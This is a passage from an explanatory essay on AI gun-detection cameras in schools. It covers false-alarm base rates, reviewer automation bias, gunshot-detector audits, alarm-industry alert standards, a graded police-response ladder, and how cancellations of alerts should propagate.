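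The same rule helps interpret the confidence score. Suppose that on test images, half of which contain guns, the software is right nine times out of ten when it gives a score of 0.9. That score raises the odds of a gun from even to 9 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 9. On a school's cameras, where perhaps one gun-like object in a thousand is a gun, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of slightly under one percent.

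### What the machine's suggestion does to the reviewer

The reviewer sees the picture because software has flagged it, often with a box drawn around the suspected gun. This may influence the reviewer's judgment, which the calculation so far has treated as independent. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence is against it *automation bias*. Chad Marlow of the ACLU predicts that a reviewer in a hurry will lean towards "weapon". This is an opinion, but experiments in medicine give it some support.

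In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard risk categories, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of the images when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to about 45 percent. Experience reduced the drop but didn't prevent it, so hiring veterans and former police officers to review alerts may help less than an employer hopes.

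Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors, who had all taken a course on AI, to diagnose with suggestions from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, while the others scored 85 percent.

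Reading a mammogram is harder than recognising a rifle, so these numbers don't apply directly to gun alerts. The Baltimore County figures also suggest that reviewers there don't simply agree with the software, unless automatic filters account for most of the 96 percent. The danger is greatest when the picture is ambiguous, because a box labelled as a gun may then sway the reviewer.

A reviewer may accept a clarinet as a gun because the software has drawn a box around it. Reviewers may also make the opposite error, because people often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools among pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Gun reviewers see real guns far less often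 than that, so they may reject a real pistol because the previous 500 boxes contained phones.

Airports deal with the second problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. Vendors could test their reviewers the same way, using staged guns and harmless objects that look like guns, and tell customers how often the reviewers get each kind right. Schools would then know the likelihood ratio of a reviewer's "yes" instead of guessing it.

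### What auditors found about gunshot alerts

Police have used gunshot detectors for much longer than gun-detecting cameras, and city auditors have compared thousands of gunshot alerts with what officers found. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, from a company now called SoundThinking. When its software flags a possible gunshot, an employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, so a person had reviewed every alert in these audits.

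The oldest of them is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covers January 2020 to May 2021. In those 17 months, Chicago sent police to 50,176 alerts that the company's reviewers had classed as probable gunshots. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated a gun crime, or 10.9 percent of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1 percent of all alerts. Police rules nonetheless gave the alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress. Officers documented stopping 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts and recovered at least one gun in 152 of those cases.

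SoundThinking objects, in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that the inspector general audited how police used the system, not how accurate it was, and that the data were incomplete. The objection has some merit, because failing to find evidence of a shot doesn't prove that the alert was false. Someone can fire a gun, miss everybody and drive off with the casings still in the car, leaving nothing for officers to find.

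The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings in the eight months it sampled. In June 2023, officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts and found that 47 were unfounded, for instance because the noise came from firecrackers. The other 771 remained unconfirmed. The share of alerts that were real gunfire could therefore be anywhere from 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed ones were real, to 95 percent, if all of them were. The police department argued that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it did not keep the data needed to count them.

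New York's contract made the uncertainty easy to ignore. It required a score of at least 90 percent on this measure:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the sensors missed + shootings the system or its reviewers wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78 percent. If it had also sent alerts for 165 bursts of fireworks, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or 90 percent, and met its target. A contract for gun-detecting cameras could easily contain the same mistake if the buyer thinks only about missed guns.

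The detectors do have some value. In June 2023, New York police reached the scene of a ShotSpotter alert in an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds, 98 seconds faster than for 911 calls about shots outdoors. In Pittsburgh, the city controller's August 2025 audit found responses about 63 percent faster with ShotSpotter, but no surge in arrests and no significant fall in gun incidents, TribLive reports. Chicago has stopped using ShotSpotter but still plans to test gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

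### The gun that no camera flagged

A stricter confidence threshold would stop more false alarms but would also miss more real guns. A missed gun can end in deaths, as it did at Antioch High School, where Omnilert's software was running but gave no warning. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student entered the cafeteria and fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Metro Nashville's *Antioch High School shooting case investigative update*. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself.

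Explanations for this differ. A district spokesman said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had connected only about a quarter of the school's cameras and that the one connected camera in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. It also said the gunman seemed to have kept the weapon hidden until he reached the cafeteria. Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman shot in the arm, is suing Omnilert. His complaint, according to Matthews, alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how distance, lighting, camera placement and visibility limit its software.

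Neither explanation attributes the miss to a strict threshold. If Omnilert is right, no threshold would have helped, because the camera had no view of the gun. The district's explanation would make the case closer to a threshold problem, because a distant gun covers very few pixels and tends to get a low score. Detections of distant guns are therefore among the first that a stricter threshold would discard, so a school that raised its threshold after a false alarm would make this kind of miss more likely.

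It's less clear what an alert would have achieved. Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, says in Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. At Antioch the shooting would have been over by then, though an alert might still have brought help to the wounded sooner. A response that fast could save lives in a longer attack, or one that begins in the car park.

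It makes sense to set a low threshold for sending alerts to reviewers but a strict standard for calling an alert verified. A low threshold takes more of reviewers' time and makes real guns even rarer among the pictures they check, which is another reason to test reviewers with staged images of guns. But it need not send more armed officers after harmless people, as long as reviewers can reject an alert or say that they cannot tell.

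### A test for reviewers

Before deciding, a reviewer should be able to see:

- the whole frame as well as the enlarged object
- a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment
- the camera's location and the time of the picture
- a live view from the nearest camera, if there is one

If the sensor produces no picture, the reviewer needs a camera view from the same place or a report from someone there. The screen should hide the confidence score and any earlier reviewer's verdict until the reviewer has entered an answer, to keep the second opinion as independent as possible.

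The reviewer then answers five questions:

1. What is the object, and which visible features show it?
2. What harmless object could look like this from the same angle?
3. What is the person doing with it?
4. Does anyone in the building know of an explanation, such as a play, a drill or a dress-up day?
5. Does the evidence show the threat that the alert reports? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

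An alert is verified only when someone with the authority to verify it answers "yes". If that person answers "no", the alert should be cancelled. If they answer "cannot tell", the alert remains unverified, and anyone who passes it on should say that it is unverified.

The reviewer should record their name and role, the time, what they looked at, whom they called, what they were told and a one-sentence reason. The reason should be specific enough for a dispatcher with the same picture to check, so "Looks like a gun" is too vague, but "Stock against the shoulder, magazine visible below the barrel" is acceptable.

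At Lawton Chiles, a reviewer using this test could have described a long, dark object at shoulder height but would have had trouble naming a feature that only a rifle has. A call to the school office might have revealed that it was a dress-up day. If nobody had picked up, the reviewer should have answered "cannot tell". The police might still have sent an officer, but he would have known from the start that nobody had identified a rifle.

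## Who may call the police and how strong the response may be

After a reviewer has answered "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", somebody still has to decide whether to involve the police and what the police should do. Involving the police requires authority, but the strength of their response should depend on the evidence, whatever the rank of the person who called them. The Kenwood principal had no authority to escalate the alert, but even if the superintendent had sent it, the picture would not have justified drawn guns.

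### Reviewers and their deputies

Baltimore County's rule has the Department of School Safety decide on each alert, but that is little help to a principal at seven in the evening unless a particular person answers the department's phone. A workable rule names the person who reviews alerts at each hour of the week and the person who takes over if the first doesn't answer, and it gives a phone number for each.

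A deputy needs the same powers as the reviewer to validate and cancel alerts. A deputy who can't cancel alerts can only send the police, while having to find a superior to validate an alert would delay the response to a real gunman.

After-hours staff need to handle questions about alerts as well as the alerts themselves. Baltimore County's administrators are now supposed to contact two executive directors, who could both be asleep or on a plane. A single duty phone that reviewers hand over at the end of each shift would be more reliable. The district could probably afford one, since, according to Matthews, it allocates $560,000 a year, or about $5.09 per student, to Omnilert's monitoring service.

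If one reviewer sees a pistol and the other sees a phone, their joint answer is "cannot tell", and the police response should match that answer.

### Awareness-only notices

The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert also alerts principals and safety assistants inside the building. Telling them immediately makes sense because they can lock a door within seconds. But someone who sees an apparent gun will want to act, and a notice marked "for awareness" doesn't tell them how. The notice should say that they may bring students indoors, lock the doors, and tell the duty reviewer anything that might explain the picture. The alert's current status and the duty number should appear above the picture, where zooming in won't hide them.

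Ten of the fifteen people who received the Kenwood alert worked for the police department. If any of them could send a police car, giving them the alert was an escalation, whatever the district called the notice. Officers who don't review alerts should get a copy only after a reviewer answers "yes" or "cannot tell", or doesn't answer in time.

### Side channels

A *side channel* is any route for an alert to reach the police without going through an authorised reviewer. The most likely one in a school is someone telling the school resource officer about the alert. Baltimore County has 85 of these officers, based at middle and high schools and moving between elementary schools, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *September 10, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They are easy to find, know the staff, and can call a precinct directly.

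Forbidding staff to use this route would be a mistake. CBS News' *14-year-old with loaded handgun prompts temporary lockdown at Parkville High School* reports that administrators learned of a possible weapon in the building, locked the school down and contacted their resource officer, who called the county police. A student did have a loaded handgun. The message took the same route as at Kenwood, and a rule against telling the resource officer would have slowed the response to a real gun.

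The restriction should therefore apply to alerts, not to resource officers. An officer who hears about an alert should call the duty reviewer to check its status before calling the precinct, but one who hears that a teacher has seen a pistol in a bag should call the precinct at once.

### What the caller saw

Anyone may call 911, and no school should discipline an employee for doing so in good faith. The dispatch centre can find out what the report is based on by asking, "Did you see the gun yourself, or did you learn of it from an alert?" If the caller has only the alert, the dispatcher should ask when the camera took the picture, record the call as an AI alert, and contact the duty reviewer. Calls based only on the alert add no new evidence, no matter how many people call about the same picture.

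Some callers fall between the two answers:

- A principal reads an alert, looks out of the window and sees a boy with something dark in his hand. The principal is now a witness, but one whom the alert has led to expect a gun. The accurate report is that the principal saw a dark object and that software flagged it as a gun.
- A guard watching a live camera sees a man take out a pistol, and no software has flagged anything. The guard is a witness too, and can describe what the man is doing now.
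- A parent rings because a child has texted that "there's a gun alert". This is a third-hand report of an alert, however frightened the parent is.

A witness can also be wrong. CBS News' *False report of gun in Baltimore high school prompts lockdown* describes how Dunbar High School locked down for several hours after a student reported seeing a person with a weapon. City police, school officers and sheriff's deputies searched the school and found no gun. But a dispatcher can ask a witness what the person was wearing and which way they went, while someone who has only read an alert can describe no more than the picture.

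### AVS-01, the alarm industry's scale for burglaries

Alarm companies have long had to decide when to call the police about a signal from a sensor. Their US trade body, The Monitoring Association, has written a scale for burglar alarms, which it explains in *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*. ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, which accredits the association to write such standards. The scale has five levels:

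- Level 0: the monitoring centre makes no call to the police, for instance because an authorised person has explained the alarm.
- Level 1: the centre calls the police with little or no information beyond the alarm itself.
- Level 2: somebody is in the building, or very probably is, and nobody knows why.
- Level 3: there is a confirmed threat to property, such as a broken window.
- Level 4: there is a confirmed threat to life.

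A marked-up draft of the 2024 revision of The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* sets out what an operator must do before calling the dispatch centre. Every alarm starts at Level 1. At Levels 1 and 2, the operator first tries several times to find out from the people responsible for the building whether the alarm is false. The same applies at Level 3 unless the local authorities have agreed to an immediate call. At Level 4, the operator calls the dispatch centre immediately.

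Suppose a motion sensor trips in a school's music corridor at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The alarm starts at Level 1, and the operator rings the school's contacts, but nobody answers. A camera then shows a man the operator can't identify, which raises the alarm to Level 2. When he breaks the glass door of a cupboard, the alarm rises to Level 3. He takes out something long and dark, and the camera software labels it a rifle.

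Whether this is Level 4 depends on how the operator reads the standard. One of its Level 4 examples is weapons "presented in a life-threatening manner", and software may supply the confirmation. A man carrying a long object at his side is not presenting it that way, so the careful choice is still Level 3, with a note that he may have a weapon. But an operator who trusts the software will choose Level 4 and stop calling the contacts, because the standard drops those calls at the level where a mistake is most dangerous. If the man is a band teacher who has lost his key, a caretaker might have explained this on the next call, and the alarm would have dropped to Level 0.

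The AVS-01 alarm level helps police decide which call to answer first, but the standard leaves them to decide how many officers to send and what those officers should do there. The standard also applies only to intrusions, in which a sensor detects someone entering while the alarm is armed, so it doesn't fit cameras used to detect guns in a school full of people.

### ATN-01, the scale for active threats

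The association has a separate voluntary standard for such cases, ATN-01. Security Sales & Integration's *ANSI 60-Day Public Comment Period Now Open for TMA-ATN-01* (2025) lists 1 April 2025 as the deadline for public comments on the draft. An industry council approved the standard that July. Most of the committee members listed in The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025) come from alarm and security companies. Some come from police and dispatch organisations, and none come from a school district.

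ATN-01 sorts alerts into five groups, and each group that leads to a call has its own opening words:

| Group | What the monitoring centre knows | How the operator describes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Someone is shooting, and a person or software has confirmed it | "Active shooter event" |
| B | Someone has a weapon, and a person has confirmed it | "Human Confirmed" |
| C | A sensor has detected a weapon, and no person has confirmed it | "Analytics Confirmed" |
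| D | There are signs of a threat, such as software hearing someone claim to have a gun | "Non-Confirmed" |
| E | There is no threat | No call |

In Groups A to D, the operator calls the dispatch centre first and contacts the school "at some time after" that. The customer's instructions or the monitoring centre's policy determine how soon. The operator therefore checks an unconfirmed gun alert with the school by telephone only after the police have been notified, whereas a burglar alarm in an empty warehouse gets a telephone check first. If the operator learns that the alarm was false, the standard requires a call to the dispatch centre to cancel the response.

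The clarinet alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School would probably have been in Group B if ZeroEyes's reviewer believed the clarinet was a rifle. If the reviewer was unsure and passed the alert on anyway, Group C fits better. In that case, the operator would have told the dispatcher that the alert was "Analytics Confirmed", which sounds like a finding but means that no person has confirmed anything. "Software alert, no person has confirmed a weapon" would take two seconds longer to say and be much harder to misunderstand.

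Group A has a similar problem. Software may confirm that someone is shooting, and the sample wording, "Active shooter event", omits whether a person or a program confirmed it. A microphone and a second program checking its output could therefore produce the most alarming call on the scale. Group B is titled "Weapon Present-Human confirmed", but its handling instructions allow confirmation by "humans or analytics".

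Police and schools can correct much of this without waiting for a new edition. ATN-01 allows public safety authorities to change the process through special instructions, which take precedence over the standard. A police department could require monitoring centres to ring the school's duty reviewer before or while reporting a Group C alert, and to state in every call whether a person has seen a weapon. Customers can also give written instructions, but these alone cannot move an alert to a higher group. A school should at least insist that the operator contact its reviewer immediately.

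The standard also leaves the police to decide how strong the response should be. A police department that sends the same armed officers to every group gains very little from the classification.

### A response ladder

The response should become stronger only as the evidence does. The following ladder has five rungs:

| Rung | What people do | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reviewer checks the live cameras and telephones the building | Any alert |
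| 2 | The school brings people indoors and locks the outer doors | The reviewer can't quickly rule out a weapon |
| 3 | Officers travel to a place nearby, out of sight of the school, and wait | The reviewer answers "cannot tell", or nobody answers in time |
| 4 | Two officers go in with someone who knows the building, to look for the person in the picture | Separate evidence supports the alert, or the person has left the cameras' view and the doubt remains |
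| 5 | Officers confront the person, with guns drawn if necessary | An authorised reviewer verifies the alert, a witness reports an armed threat, someone is shooting, or the officers see the threat themselves |

The response can skip rungs. If a reviewer sees a man loading a rifle in the car park, officers should go directly to rung 5 while the school locks down. If the reviewer says "no" at any rung, the response ends.

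Many schools already have a procedure for rung 2. WTOP's *Two Montgomery Co. schools placed on 'secure' mode* (2025) explains that "secure" in the Standard Response Protocol means bringing everyone inside and locking the external doors while lessons continue. "Lockdown" is stronger and involves locking classroom doors and turning off the lights. The Montgomery County schools reportedly went on "secure" when Rockville High was the target of a swatting call, a hoax meant to bring armed police. Baltimore County has adopted a protocol based on the same framework. Ordering a "secure" requires much less evidence than risking a confrontation, because a needless "secure" only keeps students indoors for a while.

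Rung 4 will worry some officers, because they may be approaching someone with a rifle. They can move from cover to cover and watch the person from a distance, and if they see a gun, they move to rung 5 at once. This rung is meant to let them gather evidence before they give orders to anyone.

Rung 5 should include machines, because sending a drone at a student is a confrontation even if no officer is nearby. *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) describes drones that operators launch remotely and that can break through windows and help clear classrooms.

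ATN-01's groups fit the ladder fairly well if the police ask who confirmed the alert. Group C alerts belong on rung 3, and so does a Group A alert that only software has confirmed, until a person checks it or someone else reports shots. A Group B alert justifies rung 5 if the person who confirmed it had authority and judged that there was a threat. Group D covers too many situations for one rung, since it includes both an unexplained lockdown alarm and a software alert triggered by someone boasting aloud about a gun.

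### When no reviewer answers

Every procedure needs a time limit for review and a rule for what happens when it runs out. If nobody has judged the picture by then, the usual choices are to treat the silence as a yes ("send") or as a no ("hold").

To compare "send" and "hold" for alerts that reviewers don't answer in time, assume that one percent of alerts require police, slightly more than in Baltimore County. Suppose also that reviewers miss the deadline on one alert in twenty, and that real threats are as common among those alerts as among the rest. Out of 2,000 alerts, 100 would go unanswered, and one of them would require police. If "send" means an armed confrontation, it would cause 99 needless confrontations in order to reach the one real threat. "Hold" would avoid those 99 but leave the real threat without a police response.

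Sending officers to wait nearby is better than either. It leads to 99 unnecessary journeys, which cost money and carry some risk on the roads, but nobody points a gun at a student because a reviewer was unavailable. If the threat is real, the officers are already close. The harm prevented in that one case has to outweigh only the expense and risk of the 99 needless journeys.

Sixty seconds is a reasonable starting limit, and deputies should receive the alert at the same time as the main reviewer instead of half a minute later. The exact figure is a judgment, so each district should adjust it after measuring how long its reviewers take. The limit matters when the picture is unclear or nobody is looking at it. It will rarely delay a response to an obvious gun, because a reviewer who sees a rifle clearly can answer within seconds.

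After the time limit passes, the dispatch centre should receive the alert with the words "no one has reviewed this". Someone must also keep trying to reach a reviewer, or officers could be left waiting outside a school for an answer nobody is trying to get. A dispatcher with the training and authority to review the image can do so if it is available.

### The objection that checking costs lives

The obvious objection to the ladder is that checking an alert during a real shooting gives the gunman time to kill more people. FBI researchers studied 160 active-shooter incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Of the 63 whose length they could establish, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two. At Antioch High School, the gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Reviewers at Kenwood took up to two minutes, and a gunman could kill many people in that time. Those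 deaths would be worse than a wrongful handcuffing, after which a student usually goes home the same night.

The detectors also find real guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, contrasts the Doritos alert with a system in another district that identified six real firearms. Officers trained to wait may also wait too long. At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, officers entered the building within minutes and came under fire, then waited more than an hour before they confronted the gunman, who killed nineteen children and two teachers. Anyone who proposes that officers wait near a school has to explain how to prevent this from happening again.

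The Uvalde officers had heard gunfire and been shot at, so they had the evidence for rung 5 from the beginning. Officers should wait nearby only when the picture is doubtful, and only until someone hears a shot, a witness reports an armed threat, or a reviewer answers "yes". They should hear this rule before they set out, and they should not need a supervisor's permission to act on a gunshot.

The speed of attacks is also a weaker argument for the objection than it first appears. Even if software sends police instantly, they can't arrive within 17 seconds and will seldom arrive within two minutes. In the first moments, locked doors and people already in the building matter most, and the ladder lets the school lock its doors before anyone has verified the alert. Police speed matters more in attacks that last several minutes, or when a camera detects the gun before the first shot.

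In those cases officers can travel while the review goes on. In June 2023, the drive to a gunshot alert in New York took an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds. If review takes two minutes, officers who wait for it before leaving would arrive after 5 minutes and 50 seconds. Officers who leave immediately would arrive after 3 minutes and 50 seconds, nearly two minutes after getting the reviewer's answer. A check done during the drive delays officers only if it takes longer than the drive.

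Sending officers the moment any alert arrives would mean more than 99 needless journeys for each useful one in Baltimore County. The ladder therefore sends them only after a reviewer answers "cannot tell" or a minute passes without an answer. If the gun is real and nobody is watching the screen, this delays officers by up to a minute. That delay matters, and districts can reduce it by staffing the review properly.

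The other weakness is the delay for a resource officer who is already in the building. If the officer is thirty seconds away and the review takes two minutes, waiting for the review adds a minute and a half. But the officer can use that time to get within sight of the person, and may then see what the object is before the reviewer does. An officer who sees a rifle can act immediately. Approaching exposes the officer, who may be alone, to someone who may be armed, and no rule about alerts can remove that danger. Drawing a gun because of the picture alone might make the officer safer, but it would endanger the person on camera.

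### The search of Parkville High School

Baltimore County police responded to the Omnilert alert at Parkville High School at about 5 p.m. on Friday 7 November 2025. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that they searched the school while students moved elsewhere, then gave the all-clear. District staff had held a safety update meeting two days earlier, The Baltimore Banner reports, so they presumably still had the Kenwood incident in mind.

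Neither the police nor the district appears to have said publicly who reviewed the alert. A reviewer may have validated it, as the district's procedure requires, but it may also have gone unreviewed or reached the police through a side channel. The right response would differ in each case.

If a reviewer had judged from the picture that someone was carrying a gun, rung 5 would have been available, and a search would have been a restrained choice. Finding no gun wouldn't prove the decision wrong, because the person carrying it might have left before the police arrived.

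Under the ladder, if the reviewer was unsure, officers would have moved nearby while the reviewer followed the person from camera to camera and phoned someone in the building. The district allows only validating or cancelling an alert, so it has no such intermediate option. If the person had disappeared from view, searching the school would still have been reasonable, because a possible gun would then have been somewhere in a building with students in it. Rung 4 covers this case and calls for a small group of officers, carrying the picture and guided by a member of staff.

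If nobody had reviewed the alert, officers should have waited nearby while the dispatch centre tried to find a reviewer. If the alert came through a side channel, the precinct should have rung the duty reviewer before sending anyone inside.

Moving the students was sensible in all of these cases, provided that staff knew where the suspected gunman was and did not lead them past him. If staff didn't know, keeping students behind locked doors would have been safer. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* does not mention police stopping or handcuffing anyone at Parkville. The responses at Parkville and Kenwood both began with an alert and ended without a gun, but by that account Parkville's was much better because officers searched a building instead of surrounding four teenagers.

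## How a cancellation must travel

A cancellation should change the status of the alert itself, and it is complete only when everyone who received the alert or heard about it from somebody else has the new status. At Kenwood, the reviewers were right to cancel the alert, but it looked the same on the principal's phone afterward.

A second text message is an unreliable way to cancel an alert. It arrives as a separate item that is easy to overlook, and Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* argues that a cancellation people can scroll past isn't a control. The message also goes only to the original recipients, and the sender can't tell who has read it. If the network delivers the messages in the wrong order, a recipient may read the cancellation first and mistake the original alert for a new one.

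Screenshots and forwarded images are worse because they don't show the alert's status. The software can print the alert's number, the time and the words "check status before acting" across the picture, so that an ordinary screenshot includes them. But people can crop the picture or photograph the screen with another phone, so dispatchers also need to be able to look up an alert by school and time, without its number.

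### Hawaii's 38-minute correction

Hawaii's false missile alert shows what happens when an agency can send a warning much faster than it can withdraw one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the channels that carry such alerts to phones and broadcasters, describes the event in its *Preliminary Report* (2018). At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile because a warning officer had mistaken a drill for a real attack.

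The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that US Pacific Command, which would warn the state of a real missile, quickly established that there was none. By 8:09 the agency had told the governor, according to MPR News (2018). A few minutes later it cancelled the alert in its warning system, which stopped the alert from reaching more phones but sent no new message to the phones that already had it.

The agency then posted a correction on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20, which was the first authoritative public announcement, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*. The governor repeated the post at 8:24 and blamed his delay on not knowing his Twitter password. Officials had reached all the major broadcast stations by 8:22, according to ABC Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real* (2018).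 The correction didn't reach phones until 8:45.

The agency had no procedure or prepared message for withdrawing a false alert. Its staff asked FEMA, the federal emergency agency, whether they could send a correction over the alert channels before they wrote one. The FCC concluded that neither the false alert nor the delay in correcting it "would have occurred had Hawaii implemented reasonable safeguards and protocols", as quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. One missing safeguard was a second warning officer to confirm the alert before it went out, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC later acknowledged that its own rule on state alert plans covered procedures for sending emergency information but specified none for preventing or correcting false alerts.

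A gun alert goes to perhaps fifteen people instead of a whole state, so it should be much easier to correct. The reviewer still needs a prewritten cancellation that goes out by the same route as the alert and requires nobody's permission. Checking by telephone is a poor substitute when many people are frightened at once. After the Hawaii alert, many 911 calls failed to connect.

### The five states of an alert

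For a cancellation to change the alert itself, each alert needs a single numbered record, and every message about the alert should display the record's current status. Engineers call this kind of record a *state machine*. It is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states, and only certain changes between them are possible. An alert needs five:

- *Raised*: software has flagged something, and no authorised reviewer has opened the evidence.
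- *Under review*: a reviewer has opened the evidence but has not answered "yes" or "no".
- *Verified*: an authorised reviewer has answered "yes".
- *Cancelled*: an authorised reviewer has answered "no" or withdrawn an earlier "yes".
- *Expired*: the evidence is too old to justify a new response, or the incident is over.

These are the permitted changes:

| From | To | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|
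| Raised | Under review | A reviewer opens the evidence |
| Under review | Verified | The reviewer answers "yes" |
| Under review | Cancelled | The reviewer answers "no" |
| Raised or under review | Expired | Ten minutes pass without a "yes" or "no" |
| Verified | Cancelled | A reviewer learns that there is no threat |
| Verified | Expired | The police close the incident |
| Cancelled or expired | Under review | A reviewer reopens the alert, for a stated reason |

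If a reviewer answers "cannot tell", the alert stays under review, and its record should show that answer. The ten-minute limit is a judgment call. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about half a mile in that time, so the picture no longer shows where the person is. Expiry doesn't mean the school is safe, so if officers are waiting nearby when an alert expires, someone still has to check the building before the officers leave.

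The table also rules out some changes. A raised alert can't become verified without a review, and a cancelled alert can't go back to being raised, even if someone forwards it or opens it late.

If a second camera flags the same bag of chips a minute after the cancellation, the software should create a new alert, because a cancellation applies only to one alert. Suppressing all further alerts from that spot could hide a real gunman who walked past next. But the software should show the cancelled alert beside the new one, so that the reviewer can recognise the same bag in a few seconds.

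### Two rules for sending police

Under a "send unless cancelled" rule, police respond to an alert unless a cancellation reaches the dispatcher in time. Under a "send only if a live check shows verified" rule, the dispatcher checks the alert's record immediately before sending officers to confront anyone, and sends them only if the current status is "verified".

The two rules respond differently when something goes wrong:

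| What goes wrong | "Send unless cancelled" | "Send only if a live check shows verified" |
|---|---|---|
| A cancellation gets lost | Police confront someone harmless | Police don't, because the record doesn't show "verified" |
| A verification gets lost | Police go anyway | The response to a real threat is late |
| A cancellation arrives late | Police may already have left | Police wait for the review, but need a recall if the alert was verified first |
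| Someone forwards a copied image | Police go, because the copy shows no cancellation | The dispatcher looks up the alert and finds the cancellation |
| The status system fails | Police go | The dispatcher has to telephone the reviewer |
| The reviewer mistakes a harmless object for a gun | Police go | Police go |

A serious argument for "send unless cancelled" is that a technical fault can never hold back the police when the gun is real. But the rule also sends police when a fault blocks a cancellation, even if no one has decided that the alarm is real. The security trade magazine SDM reports that this happened in the alarm industry when mobile networks began marking some calls as spam, which left people unable to cancel alarms and led to more false dispatches.

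Suppose that one percent of 10,000 alerts need police and that one in 100 reviewer decisions gets lost. A "send unless cancelled" rule would cause 99 needless confrontations, because 99 of the 9,900 cancellations would get lost. A "send only if a live check shows verified" rule would delay the response to one real threat, because one of the 100 verifications would get lost.

That one delay could do more harm than all 99 needless confrontations, so a failed check must not keep the police at the station. The dispatcher should respond as if no reviewer had answered, by sending officers to wait nearby while telephoning the duty reviewer. With that addition, the live check is the better rule for calls that rest on an alert. Witness reports don't have to pass it.

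### How the FBI checks a record before an arrest

American police already have a rule much like the live check. The FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is a database of wanted people, missing people and stolen property. A record that matches a search, called a *hit*, may be out of date if, for example, a court has withdrawn a warrant or an owner has recovered a stolen car. The FBI therefore requires *hit confirmation*, which it explains in the *Introduction* (2026) to its operating manual.

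Before arresting a wanted person or seizing stolen property, the agency that got the hit must ask the agency that entered the record whether this is the same person or property and whether the warrant or theft report is still outstanding. If the hit is the only basis for detaining a suspect, the agency that entered the record must answer within 10 minutes. In routine cases, such as when police already hold the person on local charges, it has an hour. It can confirm the hit, reject it, or state exactly how much longer it needs.

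If no answer comes, the agency sends a second request and copies in the officials who oversee the system for both agencies. The other agency's official must then take action that includes cancelling the record. If there is still no answer, a third request goes to FBI staff. Failing to answer can therefore lead to the record's cancellation, whereas at Kenwood an unread cancellation left the alert looking active.

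Only the agency that entered a record may cancel it, so everyone knows whom to ask. That agency must also be available 24 hours a day to confirm its records, or leave instructions for reaching someone after hours. A school district that runs gun detection in the evening should accept the same duty.

The system also retires records that agencies fail to recheck. Agencies must recheck most kinds of record after 60 to 90 days, and many of those every year after that. The FBI repeats some warnings so that officers can't easily miss them. When a search finds a Canadian warrant, the instruction not to arrest appears both above and below the record. An alert's status could likewise appear above and below its picture.

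Hit confirmation has limits as a model for gun alerts. It comes before an arrest but not necessarily before a stop, so a driver may wait at the roadside during the 10 minutes. For a gun alert, the check has to come before officers confront anyone. Ten minutes would also be too long, since the first officer reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal reported the alert. Reading a status field should take seconds, because nobody has to find a warrant.

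The database also shows why checking again is safer than waiting for a notification. It keeps most searches for five days and notifies the searcher if someone enters or changes a matching record in that time. The *Introduction* describes this service for new and changed records but does not mention cancelled ones. An officer who got a hit yesterday therefore can't assume the database would have notified them if the record had since been cancelled.

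### How alarm companies send updates to dispatchers

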